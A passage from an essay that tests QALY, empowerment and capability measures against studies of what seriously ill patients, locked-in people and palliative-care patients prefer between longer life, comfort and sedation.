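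The examples also don't show that options outweigh suffering. Suppose each bit-month adds w QALYs to the usual total. Ventilation then scores −0.2 + 48w and comfort care scores 0.2 + 16w, so ventilation scores higher only if w is above 0.0125. At that weight, a healthy person with 10 bits a month would gain 1.5 QALYs a year from her options, more than the 1 QALY she gets for the year in full health. At a sixth of that weight, her options would still add a quarter of a QALY every year, and comfort care would still score about 0.33 QALYs higher than ventilation.

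## What do seriously ill patients choose between longer life and comfort?

Researchers have given several thousand real patients choices much like those of the hypothetical woman with lung disease. Most would accept a treatment that returned them to their current health, and most would refuse one that kept them alive with a severe disability. A minority would accept both.

### Burden, outcome and likelihood

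In *Understanding the treatment preferences of seriously ill patients* (2002), Fried and colleagues questioned 226 people aged 60 or over who had a limited life expectancy because of cancer, heart failure or chronic lung disease. For each treatment described, participants chose between taking it and dying of the disease. Almost everyone (98.7%) would accept a low-burden treatment that restored their current health. The table shows how many of those people would refuse a less attractive treatment.

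| Treatment | Would refuse it and die |
|---|---|
| High burden, return to current health | 11.2% |
| Survival with severe functional impairment | 74.4% |
| Survival with cognitive impairment | 88.8% |

The outcome of treatment mattered far more to patients than its burden. But burden here meant a long hospital stay, many tests and invasive procedures, after which the patient would return to her current health. The woman on the ventilator can't expect that recovery. She will need the treatment for the rest of her life, so its burden is part of the outcome. The rates at which patients refused treatment that would leave them impaired are therefore probably a better guide to how people in her position would choose. People with lung disease gave much the same answers as people with cancer or heart failure.

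Fried and colleagues then made the outcome uncertain. Fewer people accepted the treatment as the chance of a bad outcome rose, and fewer accepted it when the bad outcome was impairment than when it was death.

That second result tells us something about quality weights. Suppose a year in a patient's current health has a weight of h, a year in the impaired state has a weight of w, and the chance of the bad outcome is p. If she refuses treatment she dies, which counts as 0. For each year at stake, treatment is worth:

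with a risk of death: (1 − p) × h

with a risk of impairment: (1 − p) × h + p × w

The two differ only by p × w. If w is above zero, the risk of impairment is better than the same risk of death, because she values living with the impairment more than dying. So if her answers are consistent, a person who accepts a risk of death but refuses the same risk of impairment must give the impaired state a weight below zero. With h at 0.6 and w at −0.3, she would refuse once the chance of impairment passed two in three.

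Many of these patients chose a risk of death over an equal risk of impairment. Empowerment and capability scores can't produce this preference. Neither score goes below zero, so both rank a risk of impairment above an equal risk of death.

### States that patients call worse than death

*What Do Hospitalized Patients Say Would Be Worse Than Death?*, a blog post from CHIBE, a research centre at the University of Pennsylvania, describes a more direct study, published in 2016. Emily Rubin, Anna Buehler and Scott Halpern asked 180 seriously ill patients in the university's hospital to rate states of health on a five-point scale, from "worse than death" to "much better than death".

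According to Live Science's *What's Worse Than Death?*, the patients rated ten states. For six of them, more than half of the patients chose "worse than death" or "neither better nor worse": incontinence, relying on a breathing machine, relying on a feeding tube, being unable to get out of bed, being confused all the time, and needing care all the time. But fewer than 5% thought life in a wheelchair would be worse than death, and more than three-quarters thought that being at home all day, or in moderate pain all the time, would be better than death. More than half said the same about living in a nursing home.

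Patients ranked constant moderate pain as better than a feeding tube. The list didn't include severe pain or breathlessness, so we can't know from it how they would have ranked the woman's distress. Still, the rankings suggest that many people fear dependence and confusion at least as much as pain.

CHIBE gives several reasons to be cautious about taking "worse than death" literally. Each question named a single problem, and people tend to give too much importance to whatever a question draws their attention to. Some patients may have imagined incontinence as part of a general decline, while others may have imagined it on its own. Most patients weren't living in the states they rated, and people often adapt to conditions they once thought they couldn't bear.

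Golan and Marcus (2012), in *Should We Provide Life-Sustaining Treatments to Patients*, cite a study of 341 people in Seattle that found 71 instances of someone rating a state as worse than death but still wanting treatment to stay alive in it. They suggest that "worse than death" may express a perception with no practical consequences. But the same study gives a reason to doubt this. After discussing the mismatch, people changed their minds about wanting treatment almost two-thirds of the time and changed their rating of the state in only 23% of cases, so the rating was usually the firmer of the two answers.

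The rating also depends on who gives it. In Seattle, 52% of all participants rated a permanent coma as worse than death, but only 28% of the nursing-home residents did.

A patient may give a health state a low rating because of how it would affect her relationships, rather than how it would feel. SAGE Palliative Medicine (2022), a journal podcast, describes interviews with 29 seriously ill older people about states equal to or worse than death. The features these states most often shared were being a burden to loved ones and being unable to maintain human connections. If the woman gives life on the ventilator a weight of −0.1 because she is afraid of exhausting her daughter, the number might rise after a frank talk with her daughter, even if the ventilator felt the same. Her doctors would have good reason to suggest that talk, but if she still refused the ventilator afterwards, they would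 have no reason to ignore her refusal.

### How much time would patients give up?

In *Health values of hospitalized patients 80 years or older*, Tsevat, Dawson and colleagues (1998) used a time trade-off question to ask 414 hospital patients how they valued their current health. On average, the patients considered 12 months in their current health equal to 9.7 months in excellent health, a weight of 0.81.

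Few patients were close to that average. About 69% of these very old and sick patients would give up at most one month of a year of life to be in excellent health, although only 31% rated their quality of life as excellent or very good. At the other extreme, 6% would accept two weeks or less in excellent health in place of a year in their current state.

Patients' ratings of their quality of life only weakly predicted their willingness to trade time. The correlation was 0.28, so the ratings accounted for only about 8% of the variation. Depressed patients were somewhat more willing to trade. Patients who would give up less time were more likely to want resuscitation and other life-extending measures.

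*Health values of the seriously ill* reports answers to the same kind of question from 1,438 patients with a projected death rate of 50% within six months. Their average weight was 0.73, far above the average of 0.4 for Austrian palliative-care patients, whose weights came from the general public. The two groups had different illnesses, so the source of the weights may explain only part of the gap.

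In these questions, people give up time for excellent health, which no doctor can deliver. Rubin, Buehler and Halpern (2020), in *Seriously Ill Patients’ Willingness to Trade Survival Time*, offered a more realistic trade, in which patients gave up time for a less medical death. According to Becker's Hospital Review's *Seriously ill patients prefer shorter life to death in ICU, study finds*, about 180 patients chose between two futures. One was five more years of life, then death in intensive care after three weeks on a ventilator. The other was four more years, then death at home with pain medication as needed. Of these patients, 86% preferred the shorter life, while about 11% wouldn't give up any time.

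That answer is hard to explain with QALYs. If an ordinary year has a weight of 0.7, giving up the fifth year loses 0.7 QALYs. For the shorter life to have more QALYs, the three weeks in intensive care would need a weight of about −11 or lower, but the worst state in the UK value set has a weight of −0.567. According to NEJM Clinician, the longer life also included three hospitalizations. Even if these and the final illness ruined an entire year, that year would need a weight below zero for the shorter life to have more QALYs.

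Perhaps the patients cared about how their lives would end, which Velleman's view of whole lives would allow. Or perhaps they could picture three weeks on a ventilator more easily than a year that begins four years from now. Their choice fits both explanations. More than half of the patients had already been in intensive care, so many of them didn't have to rely entirely on imagination.

### Quality, length or both?

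In *Social and clinical determinants of preferences and their achievement*, Higginson, Daveson and colleagues (2017) interviewed 138 people aged 65 or over receiving palliative care in London, Dublin or New York. They asked directly which would be more important with limited time to live: extending life, improving the quality of the time left, or both equally.

Thomsen, Trigui and colleagues (2026), in *Living longer or living better*, asked 202 survivors of head and neck cancer in Germany how much they agreed with statements about quality of life and statements about length of life. They counted a person as preferring one over the other if that person's average agreement with its statements was more than half a point higher on a five-point scale.

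*Quality of life versus length of life considerations in cancer patients* (Shrestha, Martin and colleagues, 2019) reviews 30 studies, including a British study of 225 women with ovarian cancer.

| Patients | Quality first | Both, or no clear preference | Length first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Palliative care, three cities | 54% | 39% | 3% |
| Head and neck cancer survivors | 53% | 25% | 22% |
| Women with ovarian cancer | 33% | 57% | 9% |

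Few people in any of these groups put length of life first. The palliative-care figures probably overstate the difference, because doctors had already referred these patients to a service that focuses on comfort, and people who badly wanted to keep treating the disease may never have reached it.

The middle column is harder to interpret. Someone who says both matter equally hasn't said which she would choose if she couldn't have both, and the woman with lung disease can't. *Recognizing difficult trade-offs* (Howard, Bansback and colleagues, 2017) shows that people may have thought little about this choice. The researchers asked 810 Canadian patients aged 50 or over, most in fairly good health, to rate the importance of various values near the end of life. The median rating out of 10 was 10 for being comfortable and 8 for living as long as possible. The researchers had expected people who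 cared more about one to care less about the other, but the correlation was slightly positive, at 0.08. The ratings were also almost unrelated to whether a person would want life support.

The German answers conflict in a similar way. About 61% of the survivors mostly or completely agreed that they would accept a hard-to-bear treatment if it raised their chance of living longer by even one percent. But 53% put quality of life first, so at least 28 of the 202 survivors must have given both answers.

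A discrete choice experiment asks people to choose between complete packages, such as a longer life with severe pain and a shorter one without it. The researcher varies the packages and infers from the choices how much weight people give each feature. In small groups of people with advanced cancer, willingness to pay to avoid severe pain was about the same as willingness to pay for another year of life. Such averages may describe hardly any patients if preferences differ widely. Finkelstein and colleagues found three groups among adults with cancer: one favoured palliative care, another favoured life-extending treatment, and the third was willing to trade between quality and length. Reed and colleagues found four groups, which differed in how they weighed survival, cost and physical functioning.

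Some patients who are not close to death will also give up years of life to avoid a lasting impairment. In *Treatment decision-making and quality of life versus length of life preferences*, Martin, Banks and colleagues (2025) reviewed 14 studies of older patients with early-stage cancer, which doctors can often cure. Four of the studies examined the trade-off between quality and length of life, and patients prioritized quality in three of them. In one Dutch study of prostate cancer, 86% of the older men chose a lower dose of radiation to avoid severe bowel or urinary problems, although it shortened their predicted life expectancy by a year. Among younger men, who stood to lose up to four years, 59% chose the lower dose.

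### Patients who want all the time they can get

Many patients in the same literature choose longer life. In a study of 124 New Zealand patients whose cancer had spread, included in Shrestha and colleagues' review, 37% were prepared to trade time for better quality of life, 24% didn't want to trade any, and 39% felt too well to consider it. In a Brazilian study, 21% of patients with cancer would choose treatment that prolonged survival whatever their quality of life, compared with 15% who would choose to optimize quality of life. About a third of a small group of German melanoma patients would rather live one month longer than have a better quality of life at the end.

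Studies differ widely on how many patients would accept chemotherapy for one more week of life. Shrestha and colleagues describe an American study of 81 people who had finished chemotherapy for advanced lung cancer. Only 6% would have it again for one extra week, and 11% wouldn't have it even for 24 extra months. *Treatment Classification by Intent in Oncology* (Fekete, Fekete and Kacsó, 2024) cites a study by Wright and colleagues in which 86% of patients who received chemotherapy near the end of life said they would want it if it might extend their lives by a week, as did 60% of those who didn't receive it.

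The wording may explain part of the gap. The lung cancer study looked for the smallest gain in survival that would make chemotherapy worthwhile, which encourages people to weigh harms against benefits, while the phrase "might extend your life" encourages hope. Wright's patients also didn't seem to see choosing chemotherapy as giving up comfort. Only 39% of the first group preferred life-prolonging care to comfort care, so at least 47% would have accepted chemotherapy for a possible extra week of life without expressing that preference.

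But it would be wrong to dismiss all of these people as confused. Some may be waiting for a birth or a wedding, and nobody needs such a reason to want to stay alive. An assistant that talked such a patient out of treatment because most people in her position prefer comfort would make the same mistake as one that pressured the woman who refuses the ventilator to accept it.

### Do age, country and religion explain the differences?

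Age explains some of the differences in patients' choices. Among Thomsen and colleagues' survivors, 63% of those in their seventies and above put quality first and 13% put length first. Under 50, 33% chose quality and 42% chose length, but that group had only 12 people. Shrestha and colleagues also conclude that older patients lean towards quality, and suggest that declining health may be part of the reason. But Martin and colleagues describe a study of 244 patients in which age had no significant effect on decisions about aggressive treatment.

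Health has a less consistent effect. In most of the studies that Shrestha and colleagues reviewed, healthier patients put more value on length of life, but in an early Dutch study, patients with poorer physical function did. Among German cancer survivors, 24.5% of those with stage IV tumours put length first, compared with 10.6% of those with stage I. Nearly nine in ten of the survivors were free of cancer when they answered, so those with stage IV tumours may have been thinking of a hard treatment that had worked.

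Higginson and colleagues expected differences between countries but found no significant ones. They had only 15 patients in New York, so they could easily have missed a moderate difference. The Brazilian figures look very different from theirs, but they come from a different question.

Shrestha and colleagues conclude that religion didn't influence whether people with cancer preferred quality or length of life. Religion and region do seem to affect what doctors do. *End-of-life decision-making in very old critically ill patients* (Sviri, Nagata and colleagues, 2026) describes a study of 5,021 patients aged 80 or over in 21 European countries. Doctors withheld or withdrew life support less often in southern and eastern Europe than in the north. This difference in medical practice doesn't show whether patients' preferences also differ between these regions.

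### Do the answers last, and do people act on them?

A patient's stated preference is a poor guide to her care if it will soon change. *National End-of-Life-Treatment Preferences are Stable Over Time*, by Skolarus, Lin and colleagues, compared older Americans' answers in 2012 and 2018 about life-prolonging treatment at the end of life. Physician's Weekly reports that among those who would have refused treatment in 2012, 92% gave the same answer in 2018 for a scenario with severe disability, and 86% did for one with severe pain. *Stability over time in the preferences of older persons for life-sustaining treatment* (2013) found that 86% of 85 older people in Granada kept the same preferences over 18 months.

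But most of these people weren't close to death. Sviri and colleagues cite a study of outpatients with advanced lung, heart or kidney disease, in which more than a third changed their minds about resuscitation or ventilation at least once in a year. NEJM Clinician describes a Yale study that interviewed 189 people with advanced illness at least every four months, for up to three years. Nearly half gave inconsistent answers about whether they would risk physical or cognitive disability to avoid death. Inconsistent answers were common even among people whose health hadn't changed.

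Average preferences can stay the same while individual patients' preferences change in both directions. Over two years, the 226 people in Fried and colleagues' study became only slightly less willing to accept highly burdensome treatment or to risk severe cognitive disability. Tsevat and colleagues found a small shift the other way. Patients who were still alive after a year would give up about half a month less out of 12 than at first. The preferences of those who had died might have shifted in the opposite direction.

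So the woman might change her mind about the ventilator, and her doctors should ask her more than once. Her refusal is no less binding on the day she gives it. Asking again doesn't favour treatment, since a patient who has agreed to a ventilator may also change her mind.

Less evidence exists on whether people act on their stated preferences. In the Health, Aging, and Body Composition study of very old Americans, people who said they wanted most of the aggressive treatments on a list were no more likely than others to receive inpatient or emergency care. This is a weak test, because someone who has refused a ventilator in advance still goes to hospital with a broken hip. The treatment people receive also depends on what doctors offer.

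Patients' actual decisions sometimes favour longer life more clearly than survey answers do. In a Dutch study that Shrestha and colleagues include, more than 80% of 719 women with breast cancer had chemotherapy, and length of life was an important reason. Many of them could hope for a cure, so their choice is consistent with the answers to Fried's first question, where nearly everyone accepted treatment that would restore their health.

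Patients' choices also depend on how long they expect to live. In an American study of 917 people with advanced lung or colon cancer, those who expected to live more than six months wanted life-prolonging treatment. A patient with the same values and a more accurate forecast might have chosen comfort. Doctors can contribute to patients' overestimates. Sviri and colleagues point out that doctors' forecasts for terminally ill patients tend to be too optimistic.

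### Can anyone else answer for the patient?

Once a patient can no longer decide, a surrogate, usually a close relative, has to say what the patient would have wanted. Sviri and colleagues cite a review in which surrogates were wrong about patients' treatment preferences in a third of cases. Surrogates the patients had chosen themselves also made these mistakes.

Tsevat and colleagues found that, on average, surrogates slightly overestimated how much time patients would give up for excellent health, by 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1. But one surrogate in five overestimated it by at least 0.25, or three months in every 12.

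An error of that size could easily change which treatment the woman gets. Ventilation yields more QALYs than comfort care if she gives life on a ventilator a weight above 0.1. If she would give it 0.3 and her daughter guesses 0.05, the daughter will turn down a treatment her mother would have wanted. With the opposite error, the woman would spend two years on a ventilator against her wishes.

Sviri and colleagues also describe a trial in which clinicians were often wrong about patients' wishes for life-sustaining treatment. Apart from quality of life and depression, few of the facts Tsevat and colleagues had about a patient helped to predict her answer. They conclude that doctors should ask very old patients directly. An assistant with far more data about a person might predict better than a relative can, but it would still need to check its prediction with her while she can answer.

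### What would a measure have to reproduce?

Any measure that ranks treatments for individual patients has to allow for differences in what they want. A doctor who followed the majority in Fried's study would let patients die if treatment would leave them with severe functional impairment. That would be the wrong choice for about one in four of them, while treating them all would be wrong for the rest. A QALY calculation has the same problem unless it uses each patient's own weight for quality of life.

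The measure also has to give more weight to what a person will be able to do and think than to survival alone. The evidence partly supports empowerment here. Most of the states that patients dread take away control. Patients worry much less about needing a wheelchair, which leaves a person with many options. Empowerment would rank many of these states in roughly the right order, but it has the problem of ranking them all above death.

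A threshold could change that. Suppose each month adds its bits minus some minimum, c, so that a month below the minimum lowers the total. Ventilation then scores 24 × (2 − c) for the woman, and comfort care scores 4 × (4 − c). The two are equal when c is 1.6, and comfort care scores higher when c is above 1.6. With c at 2.5, for example, ventilation scores −12 and comfort care scores 6.

But patients would set the threshold in very different places. About a quarter of Fried's participants would accept life with severe functional impairment, and one in nine would accept life with cognitive impairment, so their thresholds would have to be low or zero. Finding the right value for a particular patient would require asking her, and she could instead say which treatment she wants. A threshold also does not account for distress. With c at 2.5, the man in severe pain who has 10 bits a month would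 still score 7.5.

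## How do people with locked-in syndrome rate their own lives?

Most of the hospital patients in the Pennsylvania study who rated life with a feeding tube or a breathing machine weren't living with one. Many people with locked-in syndrome use these devices, so they can report from experience what such a life is like.

Locked-in syndrome leaves a person conscious and able to think, but almost completely paralysed and unable to speak. The usual cause is a stroke in the brainstem. *Understanding the Psychological Well-being of Patients With Locked-in Syndrome* (Yoshiki, Morimoto and Urayama, 2023) describes three forms. People with the classic form can still blink and move their eyes up and down. Those with the incomplete form can move a little more, perhaps a finger, and those with the total form can't even move their eyes. Most people communicate by blinking for yes when a helper asks a question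 or points to letters. Others type by looking at letters on a screen that tracks their gaze.

Many people die soon after the stroke, but those who survive the first months can live a long time. *Quality of life in patients with locked-in syndrome* (Rousseau, Baumstarck and colleagues, 2015) cites a ten-year survival rate of 83% among patients whose condition has become stable.

The syndrome can also develop slowly in amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS), the most common form of motor neurone disease, which destroys the nerve cells that control movement. Most people with ALS who become locked in depend on a ventilator.

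### What locked-in people report

For *A survey on self-assessed well-being in a cohort of chronic locked-in syndrome* (2011), Bruno, Bernheim and colleagues wrote to 168 members of a French patients' association. Ninety-one replied (54%), and 65 answered enough questions to be included. These 65 people rated their lives from −5, as bad as the worst period they had ever known, to +5, as good as the best period before they became locked in. Forty-seven (72%) chose 0 or higher, which the researchers counted as happy, and 18 (28%) chose a negative number. The median rating was +3 in the happy group and −4 in the other. Of the 59 people who answered a question about euthanasia, four (7%) wished for it.

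The happy share would be 28% if all 103 people missing from the ratings were unhappy, and 89% if they were all happy. Neither extreme is likely, but Bruno and colleagues think most of the biases made their results too favourable. People who skipped the questions about quality of life had more pain than those who answered, and patients needed a helper to pass on their answers. About half of the 65 had also recovered some speech, and 70% some movement in their limbs, so many could do more than blink.

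People who rated their lives well didn't always want to be kept alive. Overall, 58% didn't want to be resuscitated if their hearts stopped, and only about half of the happy group wanted to be.

Rousseau and colleagues surveyed members of the same association in 2007 and again in 2013. Thirty people rated their lives both times. Eleven gave a higher rating the second time, ten the same and nine a lower one. One person had wished for euthanasia in 2007 and no longer did in 2013, but only 15 of the 23 people who had wanted resuscitation still wanted it. The researchers had originally sent 197 questionnaires, so the 30 may not be typical.

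People with ALS gave more mixed ratings. Kuzma-Kozakiewicz, Andersen and colleagues (2019), in *An observational study on quality of life and preferences to sustain life*, interviewed 19 locked-in people in Poland, who answered by blinking or with an eye tracker. On the same scale from −5 to +5, eleven rated their lives positively and eight negatively. All 17 who had a ventilator connected through the neck would choose it again, including at least six who rated their lives negatively. Two of the 19 had a clinically significant wish to die sooner.

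Only 24% of the caregivers the researchers contacted responded. Polish law also gives patients no way to stop this kind of ventilation, and people may find it harder to say they regret a treatment they can't end.

*Quality of life and mental health in the locked-in-state* (Aust, Linse and colleagues, 2022) studied 15 locked-in people with ALS in Germany and their partners. Nine of the 11 on invasive ventilation would choose it again, and two wouldn't. The patients' ratings depended on the question. Asked to rate their overall quality of life out of 10, they gave a median of 4, compared with 5 for their partners. Asked to pick the five most important areas of their lives and rate their satisfaction with each, they scored 66 out of 100, compared with 65 for their partners. Many picked family or marriage and were very satisfied with it. Nearly half of the patients were taking antidepressants,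 so their mood might have been worse without treatment.

Yoshiki and colleagues reviewed 13 studies and concluded that people with locked-in syndrome generally have reasonable psychological well-being. They also report that between 27% and 68% have had thoughts of suicide or euthanasia. The 68% figure seems to be a mistake, because it is the share of Bruno's participants who had never had suicidal thoughts. But 53% of the people in Bruno's survey had considered euthanasia at some time, while 7% wished for it when surveyed.

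These patients are not quite as happy as other people. *Quality of life and depression in patients with amyotrophic lateral sclerosis* compared 314 people with ALS to 311 healthy people of similar age, sex and education, and found that those with ALS rated their lives lower.

### Why do people rate such lives well?

In 1999, Albrecht and Devlieger drew attention to the disability paradox, in which many people with severe disabilities rate their lives as good when others expect them to be bad. *What underlies the difference between self-reported health and disability after stroke?* describes Albrecht and Devlieger's interviews with 153 disabled people. Of those with moderate to serious disabilities, 54.3% said their quality of life was good or excellent. According to *The silver linings of Parkinson’s disease*, the people who gave worse ratings often reported pain and fatigue.

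Adaptation may be part of the explanation. People find new things to do and new ways to do old ones, and the first shock passes. In Bruno's survey, people who had been locked in for longer tended to be happier. But unhappy patients may have died sooner, as the researchers point out, which would produce the same pattern even if nobody adapted. Rousseau's follow-up can't settle this, because its participants had typically been locked in for seven years when it began. Not everyone adapts, either. *An investigation of the longitudinal trajectory patterns of health-related quality of life* cites evidence that some people's well-being declines for a long time after they become disabled.

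Another explanation is response shift, in which people change the standards by which they judge their lives. A locked-in man might say "good" and mean "good for someone in my condition", which would be a measurement problem. He might also come to care less about sport and more about his family. His rating would then be accurate, because his life would contain more of what he now wants. Bruno's scale limits the measurement problem by asking people to compare their lives with their own past, and most still chose 0 or above. The choices of family and marriage in the German study suggest that changed priorities explain some of the good ratings.

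*A Matter of Taste?*, a study of people with ALS and feeding tubes, offers a different interpretation. When these people talked about their quality of life, they named the good things they still had and didn't weigh them against the bad ones. If locked-in people answer the same way, a high rating shows that their life still contains something good, but not that the good outweighs the suffering.

Healthy people may also guess wrong. When they imagine being locked in, they may think about the paralysis and forget that a locked-in father can still watch films with his child. In the Polish study, caregivers, who were mostly spouses, overestimated how depressed the patients were. In the German study, eight of 14 partners guessed too low on the questionnaire about important areas of life, and six guessed too high. So wrong guesses are probably part of the explanation, but people who know the patient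 well aren't always too pessimistic.

Finally, the people who answer surveys may be unusually content. Aust and colleagues' earlier sample had an average score of about 81, while the later one had a median of 66 on the same scale, and they think the earlier figure was high mainly because of who took part. Among people with ALS, selection begins before the survey, because those who refuse invasive ventilation usually die before they could join a study of ventilated patients. *Advance directives in amyotrophic lateral sclerosis*, which combined results from several studies, found that 46.9% of patients refused invasive ventilation and 8% chose it.

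Selection probably makes the average ratings too high, but it doesn't seem to explain them fully. In the Polish study, twelve patients had started ventilation in an emergency, seven of them without any information beforehand, and they didn't rate their lives lower than the patients who had planned it. The evidence that many locked-in people value their lives is much stronger than the evidence for any particular percentage.

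### How would the measures score these lives?

A yes-or-no code with one answer a minute carries at most 1 bit a minute. If the helper misreads one answer in ten, it carries only 0.53 bits, like the unreliable call bell. Ordinary conversation runs at about 160 words a minute, according to *Toward the Clinical Translation of Implantable Brain–Computer Interfaces for Motor Impairment*. If each word carries 10 bits, as if the speaker were choosing among 1,024 equally likely words, conversation carries 1,600 bits a minute. In total bits, a year of yes-or-no answers, one every minute, day and night, at 1 bit each, equals about five and a half hours of conversation.

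These figures aren't directly comparable to the 2 bits a month in the example of the woman on the ventilator, because they count messages and hers counts outcomes. Some locked-in people can also do more than answer questions. In 2007, 61% of Rousseau's participants could drive an electric wheelchair. But someone who can only blink for yes or no is very close to 0 on any measure of this kind, far below a healthy person, and the ratings show no such gap.

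An empowerment assistant that served only a locked-in man would still try to keep him alive, because 1 bit is more than 0. His low score matters when someone has to choose between lives. Suppose he and another person both need the last ventilator, and he would have 1 bit if he survived while the other person would have 10. With its exponents set to 1, Heitzig and Potham's 2026 metric adds a penalty for each person, just as it did for each month: 1 for someone who is dead, 0.5 for someone with 1 bit and about 0.001 for someone with 10 bits. The total penalty is about 1.001 if the locked-in man dies and 1.5 if the other person dies, so under this metric the other person would get the ventilator.

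Under the same formula, the locked-in man would get priority for a communication aid, though not for life-saving treatment. Raising him from 1 bit to 2 removes 0.25 from the total, while raising the other person from 10 to 11 removes only about 0.0005.

QALYs can undervalue these lives too. Svernling, Törnbom and colleagues gave four people the EQ-5D and a separate questionnaire that covers emotional well-being (*Locked-in syndrome in Sweden, an explorative study of persons who underwent rehabilitation*, 2019).

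| How the person communicates | EQ-5D weight | Emotional well-being (0 to 100) |
|---|---|---|
| Blinking and an alphabet board | −0.429 | 60 |
| Mainly an alphabet board | −0.166 | 76 |
| Blinking and an eye tracker | −0.166 | 76 |
| Speech and an alphabet board | 0.122 | 92 |

Three of the four scored above 62.7, the average emotional score in a group of Swedish stroke survivors. Three of the four also reported a good quality of life, so at least two of those three had a weight below zero. The weights match the old British value set. At a weight of −0.166, ten more years of life would count as a loss of 1.66 QALYs.

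A sample of four people is too small to show how often this happens, and the one with the highest weight could speak and walk a few steps with support. Bruno and colleagues also argue that the gap between patients' ratings and outsiders' expectations casts doubt on weights from healthy people. Their scale can't replace those weights, because its 0 doesn't stand for being dead. To replace them, somebody would have to ask locked-in people how much time they would trade.

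A capability measure such as ICECAP-A could come closer to how people with locked-in syndrome rate their own lives. Someone who has no independence and can't achieve anything, but has full stability, love and enjoyment, scores 0.66 under its British weights.

### What do brain–computer interfaces restore?

A brain–computer interface records brain activity and turns attempted speech or movement into words on a screen or cursor movements. In the table, each word again counts as 10 bits and each letter as 4.7, and the figures don't account for errors.

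| Means of communication | Speed | Bits a minute |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary conversation | 160 words a minute | 1,600 |
| Speech interface used at home (2026) | 56 words a minute | 560 |
| Speech interface after a brainstem stroke | 15.2 words a minute | 152 |
| Typing with an early implant | 2 letters a minute | 9 |
| Yes-or-no code | 1 answer a minute | 1 |

The 56 words a minute come from *Long-term independent use of an intracortical brain–computer interface*, published in June 2026. A paralysed man with ALS and very impaired speech used the device at home for more than 3,800 hours over nearly two years, with no researchers present. He rated 92% of his sentences as at least mostly correct. He talked with family and friends and kept a full-time job.

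Other patients had slower devices. *Invasive Brain–Computer Interface for Communication* describes the man with a brainstem stroke, whose device got about one word in four wrong. *The evolution of speech communication devices for anarthria* describes a patient with late-stage ALS who communicated at two letters a minute. Even that rate is useful to someone who would otherwise depend on a helper to ask the right question.

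There is less evidence that well-being rises with communication speed. In Bruno's survey, people who had recovered speech were more likely to be happy. In 2013, Rousseau's participants who used a yes-or-no code had a median rating of 2, compared with 3 for the others, but the difference was no longer significant after the researchers accounted for suicidal thoughts. People with electronic communication devices didn't report higher ratings than people without them. Yoshiki and colleagues describe an Italian study of 15 people whose mood improved over three months with a communication aid. These people were also recovering from recent strokes, so the aid may not have caused the improvement.

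The evidence on implants comes from individual patients. Undark's *Locked-in Syndrome and the Misplaced Presumption of Misery* (2022) reports that a completely locked-in man used an implant to ask for his favourite music, curry and films with his child. In a well-being survey, he said he was rarely sad and felt that his life had meaning. The video of the survey is unpublished, and Birbaumer, one of the researchers, warned that too few such patients have implants to support a firm conclusion.

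A good conversation probably matters a great deal to someone who has had none. But nothing in these studies suggests that increasing the rate of communication from 1 bit a minute to 560 makes well-being anywhere near 560 times as great.

### The people who want to stop

Most locked-in people may be glad to be alive, but that doesn't give the minority who want to die a reason to continue.

The chance of adapting may give people who have recently become locked in a reason to wait before choosing to die. Bruno and colleagues propose that doctors delay acting on such a request, because well-being may take up to a year to settle. Suppose the first year has a quality weight of −0.3. If the person adapts, nine more years follow with a weight of 0.5, and if not, he stops treatment after the first year. Waiting is then better than dying at once if −0.3 + 4.5p is above zero, where p is the chance that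 he adapts, so he needs a chance of only about 7%. Even on the most pessimistic reading of Bruno's survey, 28% were happy.

This is a good argument for advising him to wait, but not for making him wait. He would have to live through the bad year, and might reasonably give it a much lower weight than −0.3. BioEdge reports that the Oxford bioethicist Julian Savulescu strongly objected to refusing depressed locked-in patients who want to die. The argument also holds only if he can stop later. In Poland he couldn't, and *‘An Unimaginable Challenge’* says that stopping invasive ventilation is difficult in Japan.

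Some reasons for wanting to die, such as pain, may be treatable. In the *French Survey on Pain Perception and Management in Patients with Locked-In Syndrome*, 49% of 51 participants reported pain, and most of those didn't tell clinical staff about it. Doctors should ask about pain before they conclude that a patient's wish to die is settled, though the patient may still want to die after the pain is treated.

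The woman with lung disease has less to gain from waiting to adapt than someone who might live for decades. If her first year on the ventilator had a weight of −0.1 and she then adapted, her second year would need a weight of 0.3 for the two years to equal the 0.2 QALYs she would have at home. Her doctors can tell her that people on ventilators often come to value their lives more than they expected, and she can decide that the chance of this isn't worth a year of distress.

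## What does relieving suffering cost in consciousness and survival?

If the woman with lung disease goes home, her doctors will try to relieve her breathlessness, perhaps with small doses of morphine. If nothing relieves it, they may offer palliative sedation, which means using medicines to lower her consciousness so that she suffers less. Palliative sedation precedes an estimated 10% to 18% of deaths among palliative-care patients in Europe, according to the association's current recommendations, *Revised European Association for Palliative Care (EAPC) recommended framework on palliative sedation* (Surges, Brunsch and colleagues, 2024).

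### From symptom relief to euthanasia

Many treatments make patients drowsy, but the European Association for Palliative Care (EAPC) counts sedation as palliative sedation only if doctors lower consciousness deliberately and monitor the patient.

| Practice | Aim | Effect on consciousness |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary symptom relief | Relieve a symptom | Drowsiness is a possible side effect |
| Proportionate sedation | Relieve suffering that nothing else relieves | Lowered on purpose, as little as relief requires |
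| Continuous deep sedation until death | The same, after lighter sedation has proved insufficient | Absent until the patient dies |
| Euthanasia | End suffering by ending the patient's life | Ends with her life |

Continuous deep sedation has to be proportionate too. A doctor who makes a patient unconscious because of moderate symptoms isn't giving palliative sedation as Surges and colleagues define it.

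Preston, who co-wrote the framework, presented a draft that distinguishes sedation from euthanasia by aim, means, result and timing. Under "result", the draft describes a shorter life as an exceptional side effect of sedation, whereas euthanasia shortens life by definition.

Professionals often find definitions of palliative sedation hard to apply. *Terminological confusion about sedation in palliative care* (Kremling, 2024) reports a survey in which 32 experts and 271 members of the European Association for Palliative Care applied four published definitions to four invented cases and were right 45.4% of the time. Studies of "palliative sedation" may therefore cover different practices.

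### When do doctors offer it, and how deep does it go?

The suffering must be refractory, which means no other method is likely to relieve it soon enough and without unacceptable side effects. In the EAPC's summary, the doctor or care team judges whether the suffering is treatable, and the patient or her representative judges whether it is intolerable.

Doctors can also use sedation in an emergency when death is imminent, to give the patient a temporary rest while another treatment takes effect, or when they withdraw life support and expect the patient to suffer. The woman might need sedation during withdrawal if she tried the ventilator for three months and then asked her doctors to stop it.

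Surges and colleagues include existential suffering, such as despair at having nothing left to live for, among the possible reasons for sedation. But this kind of distress can change quickly, and people sometimes adapt to it, so it is harder to establish that nothing else will help. Surges and colleagues recommend that palliative-care experts do a full assessment first, and that any sedation be intermittent to begin with.

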